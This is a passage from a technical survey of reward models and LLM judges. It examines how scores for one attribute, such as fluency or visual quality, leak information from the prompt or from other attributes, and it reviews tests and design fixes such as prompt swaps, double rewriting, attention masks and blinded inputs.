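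Subtracting each prompt's average score can remove offsets, but it also removes real differences in quality, since some prompts get better responses than others. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski tested a version of this, subtracting the average score of 12 other responses to the same prompt. The rankings within each prompt stayed the same, but the mean rating of the selected responses fell by 0.07 to 0.33 points for all six reward models. Video would have the same problem, because a still life is easier to render well than a gymnast. The prompt-swap grid can estimate an offset without removing such differences.

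For the same reason, scores that cluster by prompt in ordinary data are not evidence of leakage. On HelpSteer2, a later dataset, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variance in the six reward models' scores and almost none of the variance in human ratings. When one fixed instruction replaced all the prompts, differences between the original prompt groups still accounted for 44% to 59% of the variance in the models' scores. Much of the clustering must therefore come from the responses, which resemble each other when they answer the same question.

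Swaps can also be much narrower than a change of topic. Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, compared prompts that differed only in the race or gender they mentioned. The Skywork reward model gave the same response a higher score when the prompt mentioned white or male people, which is an offset. The effect was larger for responses that a model had written for those prompts, which is an interaction. Demir and colleagues point out that standardizing scores within each prompt during training removes the offset but not the interaction. If a reward model favours a warm tone for one group and a direct list for another, training will still teach the model being trained to treat the two groups differently.

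Their study also shows how to handle an output that a swap would make wrong. A response that calls the patient "she" conflicts with a prompt about a man and might deserve a lower score. They therefore changed the demographic words in the response by fixed rules and left the rest alone. For video, a developer could swap in prompts that differ in one detail that the clip doesn't show, such as the dog's name.

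### Making one attribute worse at a time

Other tests keep the context fixed and change the output, as the ProbeRM edits did. These tests detect halo rather than context leakage, but they can help find where a leak comes from.

Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, designed 18 ways to damage a text, each aimed at one aspect of quality. They used GPT-4 to make these changes to 1,000 texts, including news and dialogue summaries. One summary said that Josh didn't know which brand of tablet to buy and that Brian thought other brands were better than Apple. The version altered to include conflicting facts said that Josh roughly knew and that Brian thought Apple was the best.

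For each kind of damage p_j and each criterion i, they computed the average drop in the judge's score over N texts:

$$d_{ij} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[s_i(x_n,y_n) - s_i\big(x_n,p_j(y_n)\big)\Big]$$

These drops are divided into two sets, S_T for pairs in which the damage should lower the score and S_F for pairs in which it should make no difference. A good judge would have large drops in S_T and drops of zero in S_F. Forty human annotators checked the division on a sample, and their judgments matched it 94.4% of the time when the criteria had detailed definitions.

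GPT-3.5 did not come close. These are some of its average drops:

| Damage | Fluency | Grammaticality | Coherence | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicting facts | 2.80 | 2.78 | 2.91 | 3.68 |
| Different names or things | 1.97 | 2.11 | 1.91 | 2.91 |
| Unsupported additions | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.22 | 1.18 |
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 3.65 | 1.16 | 1.22 |
| Sentences in the wrong order | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 |

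Conflicting facts lowered the grammaticality score three quarters as much as they lowered the contradiction score, even though the altered sentences were grammatical. A judge can recognize most of these conflicts only by comparing the summary with its source, so the source must have influenced the fluency and grammaticality scores, unless the altered summaries also read much worse. Unsupported additions had much less effect on those two scores. Putting the sentences in the wrong order (last row) should have lowered the coherence score but hardly did.

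GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5 at lowering the scores that should fall, but worse at leaving the other scores unchanged. Both models are now old, so these results are weak evidence about current judges, though the failed remedies may be more informative. Hu and colleagues told the judges to rely solely on the given criterion, had them list problems before scoring, and had them check their own evaluations, but none of this worked reliably. The same pattern remained even when the researchers left the criterion blank, which suggests that the judges were partly scoring the text on their general opinion of it.

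To turn this into a direct test of leakage, the developer can score the fluency of the original and damaged summaries both with and without the article. If the conflicting facts lower the fluency score by 2.8 points with the article and by 0.3 without it, 0.3 points of the drop come from how the summary reads and the other 2.5 from the article.

Bhat and Varma, in *What makes the whole?*, later used targeted damage to check statistical evidence that judges build an overall score from attribute scores. They had four models score summaries, dialogues and essays on several attributes and overall. A combination of the attribute scores accounted for 76% to 93% of the variance in the overall scores. But when they damaged one trait at a time, they found that a close fit did not guarantee that a judge would respond as the fit predicted. The traits' relative importance to the judges was also almost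 unrelated to their importance in human ratings. The structure of the rubric explained 17 times as much of the variation in this behaviour as the choice of model did, so a developer who changes the rubric should run the tests again even if the judge stays the same.

### Rewriting twice

Asking a language model to change one attribute of a text usually changes others as well. A model that makes a review more negative may also correct its spelling, and the score then reflects both changes. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) cancels much of this side effect by rewriting the text a second time.

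Let w be 1 if a response has some attribute, such as positive sentiment, and 0 if it does not, and let Re(y, w) be a rewrite of y that gives the attribute that value. For a response that has the attribute, the ordinary method compares the original with one rewrite:

$$\tilde\delta = R(x,y) - R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

RATE replaces the original with a rewrite of the rewrite, which restores the attribute:

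$$\delta = R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y,0),1)\big) - R\big(x,\mathrm{Re}(y,0)\big)$$

The rewriting model has now processed both texts, so corrected spelling raises both scores and its effect cancels out in the difference between them. For a response that lacks the attribute, the order is reversed. The average difference over all responses estimates the attribute's effect on the reward.

To test this, Reber and colleagues chose an attribute that should have no effect on the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that start with one. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant but also corrected the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. The single-rewrite method would estimate that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2.0 points. The second rewrite started with a vowel again but had no typos, and it also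 scored −5.6, so RATE correctly estimates an effect of zero. Across the dataset, the error in the single-rewrite estimates grew with the number of typos, while RATE's estimates stayed near zero.

Reber and colleagues prove that RATE gives the right answer on average under two assumptions. The side effects of rewriting must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add to the reward independently of the attribute. The first assumption fails if, for example, the model lengthens a text when making it more helpful but doesn't shorten it when making it less helpful. The second rewrite is then longer than the first, and RATE counts the extra length as helpfulness.

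On leading reward models, simply comparing long responses with short ones gave a much larger estimate of the effect of length than RATE did, so some of the "length bias" reported in the literature may come from other differences between long and short responses. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

For a multi-attribute model, the developer can compute δ separately for every head. If an answer is rewritten to be less relevant and then rewritten again to be relevant, the relevance score should differ between the two rewrites, but the fluency score should not. The same idea applies to prompts. In *Poolwise*, a language model wrote both the related prompts and the paraphrases, while the original prompts came from the dataset. A score could therefore change between an original prompt and a related one because of the writing style. Comparing the related prompt with a paraphrase instead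 should cancel most of the difference in style.

### What correlations can show

Correlations take less work than any of these tests because a developer can compute them from existing scores. A correlation matrix shows how closely each pair of attribute scores varies together. It is a reasonable way to find pairs to examine further, or two scores so similar that one is redundant. But as the worked example of halo showed, real overlap between the attributes can produce the same correlation as a fault in the evaluator.

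Factor analysis looks for a few underlying variables that could account for the whole correlation matrix. If visual quality, motion quality and alignment all correlate with each other at 0.64, a single factor that correlates with each score at 0.8 reproduces these correlations exactly, because 0.8 × 0.8 is 0.64. That factor could be the evaluator's general impression of a clip or, equally, a real difference between good and bad video models that affects all three attributes, and the calculation is the same either way.

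A test of discriminant validity compares the judge's scores with human ratings. A judge's fluency score should agree more closely with human fluency ratings than with human ratings of any other attribute. Hu and colleagues found that some of GPT-3.5's scores failed this test on SummEval, agreeing more closely with the experts' ratings of a different attribute. Such a failure is stronger evidence of leakage than a high correlation among the judge's own scores, though neither is conclusive. Haldar and colleagues report that the median expert gave 86% of the SummEval summaries a 5 for fluency. With so little variation in those ratings, even a good fluency score might agree more closely with the experts' relevance ratings, which vary more.

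A score can depend on an attribute even when its correlation with that attribute is low. Let the visual-quality score again be v + 0.2t, where v is real quality and t is alignment, both in standard deviations. If sharper clips follow their prompts slightly less well, so that v and t correlate at −0.2, the covariance between the score and alignment is −0.2 + 0.2 = 0. The score then has no correlation with alignment, even though it rises by 0.2 for each standard deviation of alignment when real quality is held fixed.

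Correlations between alignment and visual-quality scores are much more informative within a prompt-swap grid, because a clip's real visual quality is the same under every prompt. If a clip's alignment is 4, 2.5 and 1 under three prompts and its visual-quality scores are 4.2, 3.9 and 3.6, the slope of 0.2 visual-quality points per alignment point directly estimates the leak. Repeating the test with visual quality scored in a separate call would show how much of the leak comes from the judge having already written an alignment score.

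### Internal features and reported scores

The correlations among a judge's scores may also be a poor guide to how its internal vectors separate the criteria. Haldar and colleagues compared the two in Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5, using the internal features that tracked the experts' ratings. They found only 42 to 87 such features per criterion. When they shuffled the ratings among the summaries, the number fell to between 2 and 5, so chance can explain only a few of the features.

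In Gemma 3, the criteria with the most similar features were coherence and relevance, which shared 56% of the features found for either one. But its scores were most similar for coherence and fluency, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have suspected the wrong pair. Consistency and fluency had both the least similar features and the least similar scores.

Fluency had the largest gap between what the vectors contained and the scores the judges reported. Krippendorff's alpha between the reported scores and the experts' ratings was −0.42 for Gemma 3 and −0.11 for Qwen 3.5, which is worse agreement than chance. Haldar and colleagues then trained small models, called probes, to predict the experts' ratings from the fluency features. On summaries held out from training, the probes reached 0.56 and 0.60. The judges scored fluency without the article, so it can't have helped.

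Some of this gap comes from how high or low the scores were overall. Gemma 3 matched the experts' fluency rating for only 13% of the summaries, and when it differed, its rating was usually lower. Its ranking of the summaries still correlated modestly with the experts' (Kendall's τ = 0.25). The probes also had the advantage of being trained on expert ratings. When Haldar and colleagues fitted the reported scores to the same ratings, the gap narrowed but did not close.

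A probe can show that a vector contains information about fluency, but not that the judge uses it to choose a score. The probes might also have learned to recognize the summarization systems, because summaries from the same 16 systems appeared in both the training and the test data. A developer looking for leakage therefore can't treat separate internal features as proof that the score is stable. The study does suggest that some judges represent the criteria well enough to score them separately, and that the problem comes partly from how they turn the representation into a number.

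### Public benchmarks

The closest benchmarks do not test whether a score ignores its context. *Poolwise* includes the right swaps but applies them to helpfulness, which should change with the prompt. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark for reward models, tests nearly the opposite of invariance. Each item has four responses in different styles and four prompts, each asking for one of those styles. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery goes with a request for a precise legal definition, while a casual, wordy one goes with a request for an explanation suited to a workshop for teenagers. A reward model that ignored the prompt would rank the four responses the same way for all four prompts, so its top choice could be right for only one of them. One of the stronger models, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, scored about 70%.

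Neither benchmark measures context invariance directly, but *RMGAP*'s data could be used to test it. Each item has four responses and 12 prompts, made up of four originals and two paraphrases of each. A developer could score every response under every prompt for an attribute such as grammaticality, which should not depend on the requested style, then split the variance in the resulting grid of 48 scores as in the worked example. For video, developers would have to build the grid themselves. The test needs no human labels, so most of the work is generating the clips and scoring each one many times.

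## Withholding the context: token order, masks and blinded inputs

A score cannot change with the prompt if nothing in its computation depends on the prompt. Developers can ensure this by using token order and attention masks to keep the prompt from affecting the score, or by leaving the prompt out of the input. Carroll took the second approach with human raters, who judged the intelligibility of translations without seeing the Russian original. For models, this guarantee is stronger than any that training can provide, because it also holds for prompts unlike any in the training data.

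### VideoReward's data and score tokens

The clearest example is VideoReward, which Liu and colleagues trained on their 182,000 triplets. They generated 108,000 clips from 16,000 prompts in eight categories, such as animals, food and vehicles. The two clips in each triplet come from different video models. Liu and colleagues also reserved 13,000 triplets for validation, with prompts that never appear in training.

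Three annotators judged each triplet independently, and a reviewer settled any disagreement. Their guidelines assigned still-image factors to visual quality and anything that unfolds over time to motion quality, including stability between frames, consistency with physical laws and enough movement. Text alignment covered how well the video matched the prompt's subject, action, setting, style and camera movement. The annotators could see the prompt when judging all three attributes.

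VideoReward places three special tokens, one for each attribute, at different points in the input instead of computing every score from the last token's vector.

| Input, in order | Token that follows | What the token can draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Video, general instructions, visual-quality criteria | Visual quality | The video and the instructions so far |
| Motion-quality criteria | Motion quality | All of the above, including the visual-quality token |
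| Text-alignment criteria, then the prompt | Text alignment | Everything, including both earlier tokens |

VideoReward uses the same linear layer to turn each of the three tokens' final vectors into a score. The multi-head models described earlier instead apply different weights to a single vector.

For training, Liu and colleagues used a version of the Bradley-Terry formula that allows for ties:

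$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + \theta\, e^{r_B}}$$

The formula for B is the same with the scores exchanged, and a tie gets the remaining probability. With the paper's setting of θ = 5, two clips with equal scores have a 67% chance of tying, and each has a 17% chance of winning. If A leads by two points, it has a 60% chance of winning and a 38% chance of tying. Like the ordinary formula, this one cannot correct an offset, but the token order rules out an offset for visual and motion quality.

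### Why a causal mask blocks the prompt

VideoReward is built on Qwen2-VL-2B, a small vision-language model with a causal attention mask, which stops each token from drawing on later ones. In each layer, attention gives every pair of tokens a raw relevance, a number that can be positive or negative. It then converts these numbers into weights that add up to 1:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{e^{a_{ij}}}{\sum_{m} e^{a_{im}}}$$

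Here a_ij is the relevance of token j to token i, and α_ij is the share of token i's attention that goes to token j. The mask sets a_ij to minus infinity whenever j comes after i, which makes α_ij exactly zero.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the video and the prompt are one token each, and that the visual-quality token's raw relevances are 2 for the video, 1 for itself and 3 for the prompt. Without a mask, the weights would be 0.24, 0.09 and 0.67. With the mask, they are 0.73, 0.27 and 0. The mask also removes the prompt's term from the sum in the denominator, so the prompt cannot affect the weights on the video and the token itself.

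This closes the direct route in one layer, but a transformer has many layers, and information could in principle travel through other tokens. Let z_i be token i's vector after a given layer. Because of the mask, layer ℓ computes

$$z_i^{(\ell)} = F_\ell\big(z_1^{(\ell-1)}, \dots, z_i^{(\ell-1)}\big)$$

Before the first layer, each token's vector depends only on the token itself. In the first layer, the visual-quality token combines its vector with those of the video and instruction tokens, none of which contains anything from the prompt. The video and instruction tokens also come before the prompt, so their updated vectors remain free of it, and the same argument applies to every later layer. Prompt information could reach the visual-quality token indirectly only through a token that comes after the prompt but before the visual-quality token, and there is none.

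The final vector therefore depends only on the video and the fixed instructions, and so does the score. In the earlier notation, b(x) and c(x,y) are exactly zero. The motion token also comes before the prompt, so the same holds for motion quality. Both results hold for any model weights.

With VideoReward's token order, a video should get the same visual-quality score under every prompt, apart from rounding errors, which can differ slightly with the length of the input. This requires the software to prepare the video in the same way for every prompt, which VideoReward does by sampling two frames per second. Later changes to the template must also preserve the order. *LatSearch* (2026), which scores partly generated videos on the same three attributes, appends all three score tokens after the prompt, so all three scores can depend on the prompt. A prompt-swap test is therefore still useful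 for checking the software.

The mask does not prevent halo effects between attributes. The motion token can draw on the visual-quality token, and the text-alignment token can draw on both, so a sharp picture could raise the motion and alignment scores. The template includes an instruction that each evaluation "should be independent of the others", but nothing in the architecture enforces this for the later tokens. Even the visual-quality token has access to the whole video, so jerky movement can lower its score.

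### What the ablation measured

To test the design, Liu and colleagues compared VideoReward with a version that computes all three scores from one shared last token. They used a benchmark of 26,457 clip pairs with human verdicts. The table shows how often each version picked the clip people preferred, excluding ties.

| Attribute | Shared last token | Separate tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 76.31% | 75.66% |
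| Motion quality | 72.40% | 74.70% |
| Text alignment | 72.12% | 72.20% |
| Overall | 73.39% | 73.59% |

Motion accuracy improved by 2.3 points, but accuracy on visual quality, the attribute Liu and colleagues use to illustrate context leakage, fell slightly. When they counted ties, overall accuracy also fell, from 61.50% to 61.26%. The pairs come from only 420 prompts, and each version has a single set of results, so differences of less than a point may well be noise.

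The comparison also changes two things at once, since the new version uses separate tokens and puts two of them before the prompt. A third version, with separate tokens that all follow the prompt, would have shown which change helped. The gain on motion may simply come from giving motion its own vector.

On a second benchmark, of short clips from mostly older models, accuracy rose from 70.89% to 72.89%. Liu and colleagues used only VideoReward's text-alignment score there, because the clips looked so different from the training data. That score's token comes after the prompt in both versions, so hiding the prompt cannot directly explain the gain.

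None of these figures measures invariance to the prompt. Liu and colleagues say their design removes context leakage, and for the visual and motion scores this follows from the mask. But they did not score the same clip under different prompts with either version, so we don't know whether the new order fixed a large leak in the shared-token version or a negligible one.

The small fall on visual quality could be a sign of success. If text alignment influenced the annotators' verdicts on visual quality (a halo effect), a score that ignores the prompt will match those verdicts less well. The fall could also mean that the shared token relied on alignment to predict real visual quality, as the head did in the earlier two-number example. Verdicts from human annotators who had not seen the prompts would help to separate these explanations.

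### The bias that halo in the labels leaves behind

Hiding the prompt from the model does not clean the labels. Suppose again that annotators' visual-quality ratings equal real visual quality plus a fifth of text alignment. A model that cannot use the prompt, trained by least squares, learns the average rating for clips that look like y:

$$s(y) = v(y) + 0.2\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,t(x,y) \mid y\,\big]$$

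The last term is the average alignment of such clips with the prompts they were paired with in the training data. It does not depend on the current prompt, so the score passes every prompt-swap test, although it can still be wrong.

Suppose clips of a single animal have an average alignment of 4, while clips of busy crowds average 2.5 because their prompts include more requirements. The annotators' halo adds 0.8 to the animal clips and 0.5 to the crowd clips. The model then scores crowd clips 0.3 points below equally sharp animal clips under every prompt, so the interaction leakage in the labels has become a fixed bias in q(y).

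Pairwise labels might produce the opposite bias. If two clips share a prompt that asks for a crowd, the clip with too few people loses on alignment, and the halo effect makes it lose some visual-quality comparisons too. A model trained on many such pairs may learn that fuller scenes look better.

The damage is smaller when a clip's appearance carries little information about its alignment. If it carries none, the average is the same for all clips, and the halo only adds a constant to the score and noise to the training labels. Blinding the model therefore helps, but how much depends on the data. Blinding the annotators as well keeps the halo out of the labels.

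Hiding the caption would not reduce a bias that comes from the image, such as text-to-image reward models' bias towards attractive faces. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026) tested seven models, including ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv3, on 16,000 synthetic images made from 100 base images. The bias persisted whatever caption the researchers used. It was weaker in ImageReward, possibly because its annotators' instructions put the least emphasis on personal taste.

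### When the prompt comes first

Reward models for text usually place the prompt before the response, so the representation of every response token already depends on the prompt when a head computes a score. Adding a fluency token at the end therefore does not prevent the prompt from influencing the fluency score.

A developer could reverse the order and put the response first, then the fluency token, then the prompt, then a relevance token. The causal-mask argument then applies unchanged. But language models are trained mostly on text in which answers follow questions, so the model would need training on the new format, and its relevance scores might suffer. Reversal is also slower when a developer scores many responses to one long prompt, because the software can't process the prompt once and reuse the result if a different response precedes it each time.

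Another approach keeps the usual order and changes the mask. The mask must stop both the fluency token and the response tokens from attending to the prompt in every layer, because the response tokens can otherwise carry information from the prompt to the fluency token. Suppose, as a simplification, that a response token takes 30% of its first-layer vector from the prompt, and that the fluency token takes half of its second-layer vector from that response token. Then 15% of the fluency token's vector comes from the prompt, even if the fluency token can't attend to the prompt directly.

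That makes relevance harder to score. If the response tokens cannot attend to the prompt, the relevance token at the end has to make the whole comparison by itself. The model may need several such tokens, or a second copy of the response that can attend to the prompt. Position numbers also need care because, in a model that encodes absolute positions, a longer prompt shifts the response to later positions and could change its fluency score even though the mask hides the whole prompt.

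The simplest solution is to run the model twice, once on the prompt and response together to score relevance and once on the response alone to score fluency. For a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token response, the second run increases the token count by about 20%. This also works for LLM judges available only through an API, where developers can't change the mask. Haldar and colleagues used this approach, withholding the article from their judges' fluency calls.

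Even when the prompt is withheld, the response may reveal it. A judge that receives only "Here is the limerick about tax law you asked for" can guess most of the request. Swapping the real prompt while keeping the same response still can't change the score, because the guess comes from the response. But if the judge marks down a limerick for a topic it treats as unsuitable, no prompt-swap test will detect that bias.

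### Fixed prompts and greyscale clips

Many existing reward models require a prompt, so a developer who can't remove it can instead supply the same one every time. The *LongCat-Video Technical Report* (2025) describes using this method to train Meituan's video generator. Part of the training used HPSv3, a model of human preferences that gives an image and its prompt a single score, which reflects both the picture's quality and its match with the text. To measure quality alone, Meituan scored every frame with the prompt "A high-quality image" and averaged the results.

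If x₀ is the fixed prompt, the resulting score is

$$s(y) = r(x_0,y) = q(y) + b(x_0) + c(x_0,y)$$

With the fixed prompt x₀, "high-quality image", HPSv3's score cannot vary with the user's prompt. The offset b(x₀) is the same for every clip, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. But the interaction c(x₀,y) still favours clips with whatever features HPSv3 associates with the words "high-quality image".

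In the earlier example of two videos, A had the higher average but B scored higher under the third prompt. If a developer had used that as the fixed prompt, B would win every time, consistently contradicting the average. Scoring a sample of clips with several neutral prompts, such as "A photograph" or "A frame from a video", would show how much the scores depend on the wording.

LongCat-Video's visual-quality reward is also not fully blinded. To capture text alignment, the team combined the fixed-prompt score with a second HPSv3 score, which uses the clip's own caption and is averaged over the best 30% of frames. The combined reward can therefore still change with the prompt.

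For motion quality, the team fine-tuned a version of VideoReward on its own labels and converted all clips to greyscale, both in training and in use. This was meant to remove the model's preference for particular colours, not to hide the prompt. It prevents one kind of halo, in which attractive colours raise the motion score. It also delayed overfitting, as validation error began to rise later than with colour clips. The text-alignment model kept the colours because it needs them to check prompts such as a request for a red car. If the motion model also kept VideoReward's token order, its score is independent of both colour and prompt.

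*Astrolabe* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) made similar choices in training fast video generators that produce a clip piece by piece. It used greyscale clips to score motion and colour clips to score text alignment. For visual quality, it averaged HPSv3 scores over the best 30% of frames so that brief motion blur would not dominate the result. But the paper mentions no fixed prompt, and its pseudocode passes the prompt to every reward function. If HPSv3 receives the real prompt, Astrolabe's visual-quality score is calculated much like LongCat-Video's alignment score. Using a separate model for each attribute does not prevent leakage when the visual-quality model also rewards a match with the prompt.

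### Judging the image alone

*VIEScore* (Ku, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) applies blinding to LLM judges of images. The judge sees all the inputs, including the prompt and any source images, when it scores semantic consistency. It sees only the generated image when it scores perceptual quality, meaning how natural the image looks and how free it is of distortions. The method covers seven tasks, including generating an image from text, editing a photograph and combining two given objects in one scene.

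Ku and colleagues tested the effect of this choice with GPT-4V, a 2023 model, on two of the tasks. The table shows the correlation between the model's perceptual-quality scores and human ratings.

| Task | Image alone | Image and inputs | Between human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing from a text instruction | 0.43 | 0.23 | 0.51 |
| Combining several objects | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.51 |

Withholding the inputs made the judge's ratings agree much more closely with human ratings. Stureborg and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-3.5, whose fluency scores agreed slightly less with experts' scores when they removed the article. The improvement here is more notable because the human raters had seen the inputs, so any halo effect in their ratings should have favoured a judge that saw them too.

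The improvement may have little to do with leakage, though. Both tasks supply extra images, and the vision models of that period handled multiple images badly. When Ku and colleagues added an example to the judge's instructions, GPT-4o's correlation with human ratings of perceptual quality fell from 0.34 to 0.12 across all seven tasks, and its explanations showed that it was confusing the example with the image it had to rate. The source images may have caused the same confusion. A test on text-to-image generation, where the only input is a prompt, would have tested leakage more directly.

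*T2T-VICL* (2025) uses VIEScore to judge edited images and keeps the blinding. The judge assesses perceptual quality from the image alone "to avoid instruction confounds".

*VIEScore2* (Du, Ku and colleagues, 2026), the successor to VIEScore, no longer withholds the prompt when scoring perceptual quality. It uses a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter vision-language model that receives the image, the prompt and any source images together. In one pass, the model writes scores for perceptual quality and semantic consistency and marks defects on a 16-by-16 grid laid over the image. Its overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.60 with human ratings, compared with 0.49 for Gemini 3 Flash, the best general-purpose model in the comparison. However, nothing in the design prevents the prompt from affecting the perceptual-quality score.

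VIEScore2 can mark visual artifacts and mismatches with the prompt on separate grids, which might help it keep the two apart. But the main reward in its final stage of training merges the grids before checking them. A model that labelled a missing hat as a visual artifact would lose no reward if it marked the right squares. Du and colleagues could test whether the scores leak by running their model on the same images with other prompts.

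### Prompts that ask for blur, stillness or strange anatomy

Some judgments of quality need the context, which is the main objection to blinding. A user may ask for a blurred photograph, a motionless lake or a creature with three heads. VideoReward's criteria penalize blur and "abnormal body structures" under visual quality, and largely static clips under motion. VIEScore's instructions, reproduced in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), count "blurred faces" and "unusual body parts" as artifacts. A blinded evaluator can't distinguish such defects from features the user requested.

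Liu and colleagues' difficult prompts for testing text alignment include a spider with a square face and a singing banana with legs. A video model that follows these prompts produces the kind of anatomy that the visual-quality criteria penalize.

*Position* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence that reward models penalise requested styles. A language model rewrote 300 ordinary image captions to request effects that annotation guidelines describe as bad, such as poor lighting, clashing colours or a gloomy mood. Image generators then produced one picture from each original caption and one from each rewrite. Given the rewritten caption, a scorer should score the picture made from it higher. A large vision-language model, whose verdicts agreed well with people's, judged which picture followed the request better.

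| Scorer | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| BLIP-L (text-image matching only) | 96.5% |
| CLIP-L (text-image matching only) | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

HPSv3, the model that both LongCat-Video and Astrolabe use for visual quality, did worse than guessing. In one pair, where the request was for a dim, noisy image, it scored the picture that didn't match the request 11.56 and the one that did 0.17. The results from the two matching models show that the requests were not too hard to understand.

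The results were similar for real photographs. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 pictures with deliberate effects from a photography dataset and generated a clean picture of the same content for each. Although the prompt described the effect, HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale that runs from roughly 0 to 15. The gap was about 8 points for intentional blur. HPSv3 also did poorly on moods. When the prompt specified an angry face, it scored the angry version of a picture higher than the happy one only 19% of the time.

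These findings support the objection's premise that a single standard of beauty works against some users. They don't support the conclusion that evaluators should see the prompt, because HPSv3 did see it. An evaluator needs the prompt to credit a requested blur, but seeing it is evidently not enough. One likely reason is that unusual tastes seldom make it into the training data, which keeps only image pairs with more than 95% confidence in the annotators' agreement, a filter that Guo and colleagues criticize.

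Guo and colleagues also consider the objection that most people want attractive pictures, so a model that favours them is a sensible default. They accept this when the prompt leaves the style open, but not when the user has stated one. They add that the newest generators can produce both polished and deliberately rough images, so they can serve the minority without giving the majority worse results. However, they designed their prompts to provoke the conflict, so it remains unclear how often it arises in ordinary use.

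A developer can keep the visual-quality score blind and still do justice to such requests. VideoReward's guidelines already put style under text alignment, so a clip with the requested grain should gain there what it loses on visual quality. Whether it gains enough depends on the weights. Suppose a prompt asks for grainy home-movie footage, and two clips get these scores:

| | Visual quality | Motion quality | Text alignment | Equal weights | Weights 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 |
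|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grainy clip | 2.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Sharp clip | 4.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

With equal weights, the sharp clip scores higher although it doesn't follow the request. The grain lowers visual quality by two points and raises alignment by only one, because style is one of several things that alignment covers. The grainy clip scores higher only if alignment has more than twice the weight of visual quality. A gate like ArmoRM's could set such weights for this prompt without changing them for others.

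VIEScore's overall score is the geometric mean of the lowest consistency score and the lowest quality score, with no weights to adjust. A deliberately blurred image that gets 10 for consistency and 2 for quality scores 4.5 overall, while a sharp image that gets 5 and 9 scores 6.7.

Another solution is to score how much of a property the output has, not how good it is. A blinded evaluator can measure the amount of blur or movement in a clip, and a separate step can compare that amount with what the prompt asks for. A still clip of a lake would get 1 out of 5 for movement under every prompt, which would count as a success for "a motionless lake at dawn" and a failure for "waves crash against a pier". Guo and colleagues trained an evaluator of this kind, which rates lighting, colour and other dimensions without the prompt, to check whether the generators had produced the requested effects.

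If a developer decides that quality depends on the requested style, the evaluator needs the style but not the rest of the prompt. A language model could extract phrases such as "grainy 1970s footage" and pass only those to the visual-quality judge, or pass "no style requested" when there are none. The score could then change with the style but not with the animal or the setting, as long as the extracted phrases don't include them. A prompt-swap test still works for this score if each pair of prompts requests the same style for different subjects.

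## Training heads to carry different information

A developer can't always hide the context, because reward models for text usually read the prompt before the response, and retraining an existing model on a new format may cost too much. The developer can instead leave the context visible and use the training objective, or a later edit to the weights, to keep it out of the scores that shouldn't depend on it. These methods discourage dependence on the context but, unlike a mask, don't rule it out. Their developers mostly wanted to stop reward models from favouring long or flattering answers, and none tested whether a context-independent score stays fixed when the prompt changes.

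### ODIN's quality and length heads

An early example is a reward model with two linear heads on the shared last-token vector, which Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, built to remove a preference for long answers. One head gives a quality score r_Q and the other a length score r_L. The ranking loss applies the Bradley-Terry formula to their sum:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rank}} = -\log\sigma\big(r_Q(x,y_w)+r_L(x,y_w)-r_Q(x,y_l)-r_L(x,y_l)\big)$$

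The two heads therefore have to explain the annotators' choices together. A second loss decides which head explains what. With L(y) for the number of tokens in the response and ρ for correlation, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{length}} = \big|\rho(r_Q, L)\big| - \rho(r_L, L)$$

This is lowest when the length head's output correlates perfectly with length and the quality head's output has no correlation with length. The last term, |w_Q · w_L|, is an orthogonality penalty, which is zero when the two heads' weights are at right angles. Setting the quality head's weights to zero would satisfy both penalties, so training normalizes the weights to prevent that. After training, the developer discards the length head and uses r_Q alone. The only supervision beyond the usual preferences is a token count, which requires no human labeling.

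Chen and colleagues trained ODIN on about 22,000 comparisons, starting from Vicuna-7B, a 2023 chatbot. On test data, the quality score's correlation with length was −0.03, and accuracy was 69.2%, slightly below the 70.1% of an ordinary reward model. But the quality head still favoured longer responses more often than people did. It agreed with annotators 82.4% of the time when they had chosen the longer response and 45.4% when they had chosen the shorter one, compared with 86.8% and 39.3% for the ordinary model. Since annotators chose the longer response in 66% of the test pairs, these figures imply that the quality head preferred it in about 73% of pairs and the ordinary model in about 78%.

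A correlation near zero is compatible with this because it covers responses to many prompts at once. Suppose that two prompts have two responses each:

| | Length | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1, shorter response | 100 | 1.0 |
| Prompt 1, longer response | 200 | 2.0 |
| Prompt 2, shorter response | 300 | 0.5 |
| Prompt 2, longer response | 400 | 1.5 |

The longer response scores one point higher on both prompts, but the correlation between length and score is zero because the second prompt's scores are half a point lower. The ranking loss does not constrain this half-point offset, so a model could satisfy the length loss by adding offset leakage while keeping its preference for long answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection to other length corrections, which use statistics pooled over prompts and may fail when a developer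 picks the best of several responses to one prompt.

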